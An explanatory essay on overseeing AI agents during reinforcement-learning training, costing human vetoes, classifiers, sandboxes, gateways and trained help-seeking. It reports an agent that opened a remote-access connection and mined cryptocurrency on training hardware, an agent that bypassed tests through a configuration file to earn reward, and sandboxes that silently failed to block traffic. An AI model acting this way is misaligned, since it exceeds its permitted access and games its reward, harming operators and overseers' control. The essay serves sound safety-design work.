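The budget treats each action as either dangerous or harmless, but in a long task the danger can come from a combination of actions. An agent might open a folder to outside readers so that a test can run, then copy customer records into it 150 actions later to check a report. A reviewer who sees only the second action cannot tell that it exposes the records to outsiders.

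In other cases, blocking the last action comes too late. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, went back one or more steps in failed attempts at long tool-use tasks to see whether the agent could still succeed. After one step back, 95% of the attempts were still unrecoverable, and after four steps back, 76% were, so the decisive mistake had usually come earlier.

These figures concern unfinished tasks, so they probably overstate the problem for a veto. If an agent is about to delete a database, blocking the command saves the data even if the task has already failed. The figures are more relevant to harm that builds up, such as an insecure design that 50 later edits depend on.

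Li and colleagues respond with a model that scores a tool call before it runs. It estimates

V(s, a) = Pr(success | s, a)

where s is everything that has happened so far and a is the proposed call. Logs contain the outcome only for the call that the agent actually made, so the researchers trained the model on pairs of alternative calls in the same or a similar situation. They took some pairs from real logs, generated others in a simulation and had a language model judge the rest. A developer could train a similar model to predict harm instead of success, much as robotics researchers train safety critics. She would need examples of rollouts that end in harm, and a sandbox is the obvious place to collect them.

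### What the reviewer has to read

To judge a combination of actions, a person needs to know what came before. The agents in *Li²SAO* can have up to 128,000 tokens in view, or very roughly 96,000 English words, which would take more than six hours to read at 250 words a minute. A single tool output in *ThunderSync* can fill 4,096 tokens, which would take about 12 minutes. The budget allows 30 seconds for a flag, enough time to read about 125 words.

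The software therefore has to select what she sees. A useful summary would name what the action changes, state whether the task permits that change, and list earlier actions that affected the same thing. The software can compile most of this from its own logs. It should leave out the agent's explanations, as Anthropic's classifier does. Even with a good summary, some flags will take minutes to judge.

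### What happens while the agent waits

A veto also takes time from the training run. *Li²SAO* limits each rollout to one hour. If a developer spent 10 seconds reviewing each action and that time counted towards the limit, reviewing a 300-turn rollout would take 50 minutes, leaving two seconds per turn for the model to think and the tools to run.

Flagging fewer actions helps, but long rollouts will still often have to wait for a person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a rollout of 50 actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a rollout of 300 has a 70% chance. If the software updates the model only after every rollout in a batch has finished, one unanswered flag delays the whole batch. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes slow tool calls causing the same kind of delay. A batch of 128 rollouts with 50 actions each would contain about 26 false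 alarms, so practically every update would have to wait.

Many systems avoid this by updating the model from finished rollouts while others continue. Yan and colleagues point out that a waiting rollout still takes up one of a limited number of places. The developer therefore needs enough reviewers to answer flags as fast as they arrive. If each of 1,728 rollouts proposes an action every 30 seconds, the agents propose about 58 actions a second and the classifier raises a false alarm about every four seconds. If each flag takes 30 seconds to review, seven reviewers must be on duty at all times, which requires about 29 people working 40-hour weeks.

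A flag that waits overnight may also waste the rollout. The ROME team's software discards a rollout if the model has changed too much since it began, because old data makes the updates less accurate. Flagged rollouts would wait longest, so the software would discard them most often. The agent would then learn too little from attempts in which it proposed something dangerous, as it would if vetoed rollouts were deleted.

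Copying the workspace could remove most of the delay. Huang and colleagues shortened rollouts by 23% with a system that copies a running workspace, including its active programs, so that the software can run some tool calls on a guess and go back if the guess was wrong. A developer could apply the same idea to vetoes, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. When the classifier flags an action, the software would save a copy and let the agent continue as if a reviewer had refused. If the reviewer later approved the action, the software could return to the copy. Rollouts would not have to wait for a decision, and flagged actions would still run only with approval.

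### Containment as the main substitute

A sandbox makes most vetoes unnecessary, because an agent can delete every file in a disposable copy without doing any harm. It also prevents harm spread over many steps, since no combination of actions inside the copy can affect anything outside. In Amazon's system, the training software extracts only the agent's code changes from the sandbox and tests them in a separate one.

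Sandboxes with network restrictions add little time or expense to training. In Yan and colleagues' tests, rules restricting network traffic in both directions raised the typical time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. These rules protect a whole rollout for an extra 1.5 seconds of computer time, whereas reviewing 50 actions takes 500 seconds of human time. Yan and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes in three of their four groups of runs cost between 1.7% and 4% as much as the graphics processors that trained the models.

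But containment can fail without anyone noticing. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as blocking outgoing traffic, and all six could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software applied the block. In another check, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside sandboxes. The researchers have fixed both problems, and the software now accepts the label only if it also installs the block. A developer should test each restriction from inside the sandbox before training starts, and again whenever the software changes.

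Sandboxes also differ in how strongly they isolate what runs inside them. Amazon's sandboxes share the core of the operating system with other programs on the same machine, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that the sandboxes would withstand a deliberate attack by one of those programs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses hardware virtualization to run model-written code in a separate operating system. *ASTRA* (2026) gives each training task its own simulator, and the tasks share no information.

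A stricter sandbox can interfere with training. Yan and colleagues ran the reference solutions to 500 programming tasks and found that 11 received a different test result when outgoing traffic was blocked. An agent could therefore fail a task even if its solution is correct. The developer can find such tasks by running the reference solutions under the same restrictions before training, and repair or remove them.

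Isolating an agent in a sandbox does not protect the reward. One of Amazon's earlier agents used a test configuration file to bypass the tests, so it could earn rewards for work it had not done without harming anything outside the sandbox. The software now leaves such files out when it extracts the agent's changes.

A sandbox also does not teach the agent to be careful. If deleting a database carries no penalty in training, the agent has no reason to avoid it and may do the same later on a live system. The developer can correct this by adding penalties. Penalties alone are too dangerous in settings where a veto is needed, because the agent has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn from the penalty, but in a sandbox that first catastrophe does no real harm.

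### How Alibaba noticed ROME's behaviour

The ROME team found out about harmful actions from a firewall. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's security system flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular rollouts, and the team found the agent's tool calls that caused it in the logs of those rollouts. In the most serious case, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

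The title of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) overstates the evidence. *Let It Flow* describes unauthorised connections and misuse of computing power, but not a model that copied itself or left the company's servers. The team believes the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning. The matching times are good evidence that the agent's tool calls caused the traffic, but they do not establish that reinforcement learning taught the agent to make those calls.

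The firewall worked as an alarm rather than a veto, since several runs produced violations before anyone traced them to the agent. It could detect only harm that produced unusual network traffic. Still, unlike a reviewer, it monitored all the traffic from the servers without fatigue, and it stood outside the sandbox. A rule that blocked all outgoing connections by default would have stopped the remote access without anyone having to judge the agent's commands.

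The team then collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing task that gives the agent an incentive to change protected system files. They also produced examples of safe solutions for the agent to learn from. This addresses the weakness of sandboxes as a teaching method, but only for hazards that somebody has thought to include.

### When training has to reach real systems

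Some training cannot stay inside a sandbox. In *Rufus-Air*, for example, the software sends some tool calls to hosted services. An agent that learns to use a live website or a shared database can make changes that starting a fresh copy of the sandbox will not undo.

Vetoes are then most useful at the boundary between the simulation and the outside world. The developer can send every outside call through a single gateway, let through those that only read public information, and hold the rest for human review. If one action in 1,000 changes something outside, a million rollouts produce 50,000 calls to review. Reviewing them takes about 420 hours at 30 seconds each, or about 4,200 hours at five minutes each. People could then examine every such call carefully, without a classifier to choose among them. If one action in 20 changes something outside, careful review takes more than 200,000 hours,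 and improving the simulation would help more than adding reviewers.

The gateway works only if the agent has no other way out, and in the ROME case it had one. The gateway shows the reviewer only the outside call, so she may still need to know which earlier actions led to it.

### Training the agent to ask

An agent can also save human attention by learning when to ask for help. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

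In the main version, both players receive the same reward:

R = −λ·(unsafe action) − c_ask·(agent asks) − c_over·(person oversees)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. In a small grid with lava, the penalty λ was 50 and each of the two costs was 0.1. A question that the overseer answers therefore costs 0.2 in total and is worth asking when the risk of an unsafe action is above 0.4%. The agent and the overseer were both learning models. After training, they chose to ask and oversee about 28% of the time, and the agent no longer entered the lava, even though the overseer only picked a random safe move.

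Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two rewards, the agent can never gain by acting alone if doing so lowers the person's reward. When the agent and the person have the same reward, this follows immediately, because anything that raises one's reward raises the other's. The result therefore depends on the agent's reward including harm to the person, so a coding agent rewarded only for passing tests has no such reason to ask.

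They also tested the idea on 144 tool-use scenarios, using 114 for training and 30 for testing. In one scenario, a user wants to give guests access to a smart lock but doesn't make clear which guests or for how long. One language model learned the agent's role and another learned the human's, each with about 30 billion parameters. Over ten training runs, the agent asked in an average of 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The model in the human role chose to oversee in 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones.

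If these rates held over the million-rollout budget, only about four of the 500 dangerous actions would get through, compared with 85 for the classifier. But the agent would also send nearly two million safe actions to a human for review, which would take about 16,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

The rates probably would not hold. A language model played the person, so the experiment left out fatigue, delay and misunderstanding. Each scenario had only two or three points where a decision mattered, far fewer than in a long coding task. The researchers had also marked which states were risky and how harmful a mistake would be, which a developer cannot do for dangers she has not foreseen. Under this design, the person also cannot stop an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this to study what makes an agent defer, but it means their method can only supplement a veto.

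Other systems wait until the agent is stuck before asking a human for help. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent that calls a human expert after more than three failures in a row. It completed many more of the difficult tasks with this help. However, repeated failure is a poor warning of danger, because a harmful command often succeeds the first time.

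### Guiding long rollouts without making them wait

During tasks that last many hours, a person can check in occasionally and leave advice. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, using a method called Apollo (unrelated to the safety company Apollo Research). Their agents did AI research tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or designing a reward function, and a person could stay involved in one rollout for more than 30 hours.

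Two people guided the rollouts for 18 training tasks. They could check on the agent every 10 minutes while it was writing an important script, every six hours while it was training a model, and not at all while they slept. The software stored their messages and delivered them with the result of the agent's next action, so the agent never waited for them.

The researchers trained one language model, GLM-4.5, to imitate the rollouts of another, Claude Sonnet 4. They left out actions that caused errors or contradicted the human advice. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 20 test tasks.

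| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 before this training | 11.85 |
| Trained on rollouts without human guidance | 12.66 |
| Trained on guided rollouts, including bad actions | 18.46 |
| Trained on guided rollouts, without bad actions | 21.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.01 |

Human guidance accounts for most of the improvement. Fu and colleagues report a 28% gain over the unguided version, but the scores in the table imply 73%. The evidence comes from few tasks, and one of them accounts for about a quarter of the gain over the untrained model.

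The time limits of the 18 training tasks add up to 577 hours. If every task ran to its limit and each check took five minutes, checking every six hours would have taken roughly 8 hours of human time in total, and checking every 10 minutes about 290. Even checking every six hours would take nearly half an hour per task, or more than 400,000 hours for a million rollouts of the same average length. This kind of guidance therefore makes sense only for a small number of long and valuable rollouts.

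Apollo also improves the agent's work but doesn't prevent the agent from doing harm. A message arrives after the current action has run, and a person who checks every six hours may be hours late. A developer using Apollo on a long task would still need a sandbox around the agent and a gateway that holds irreversible outside actions until someone reviews them.
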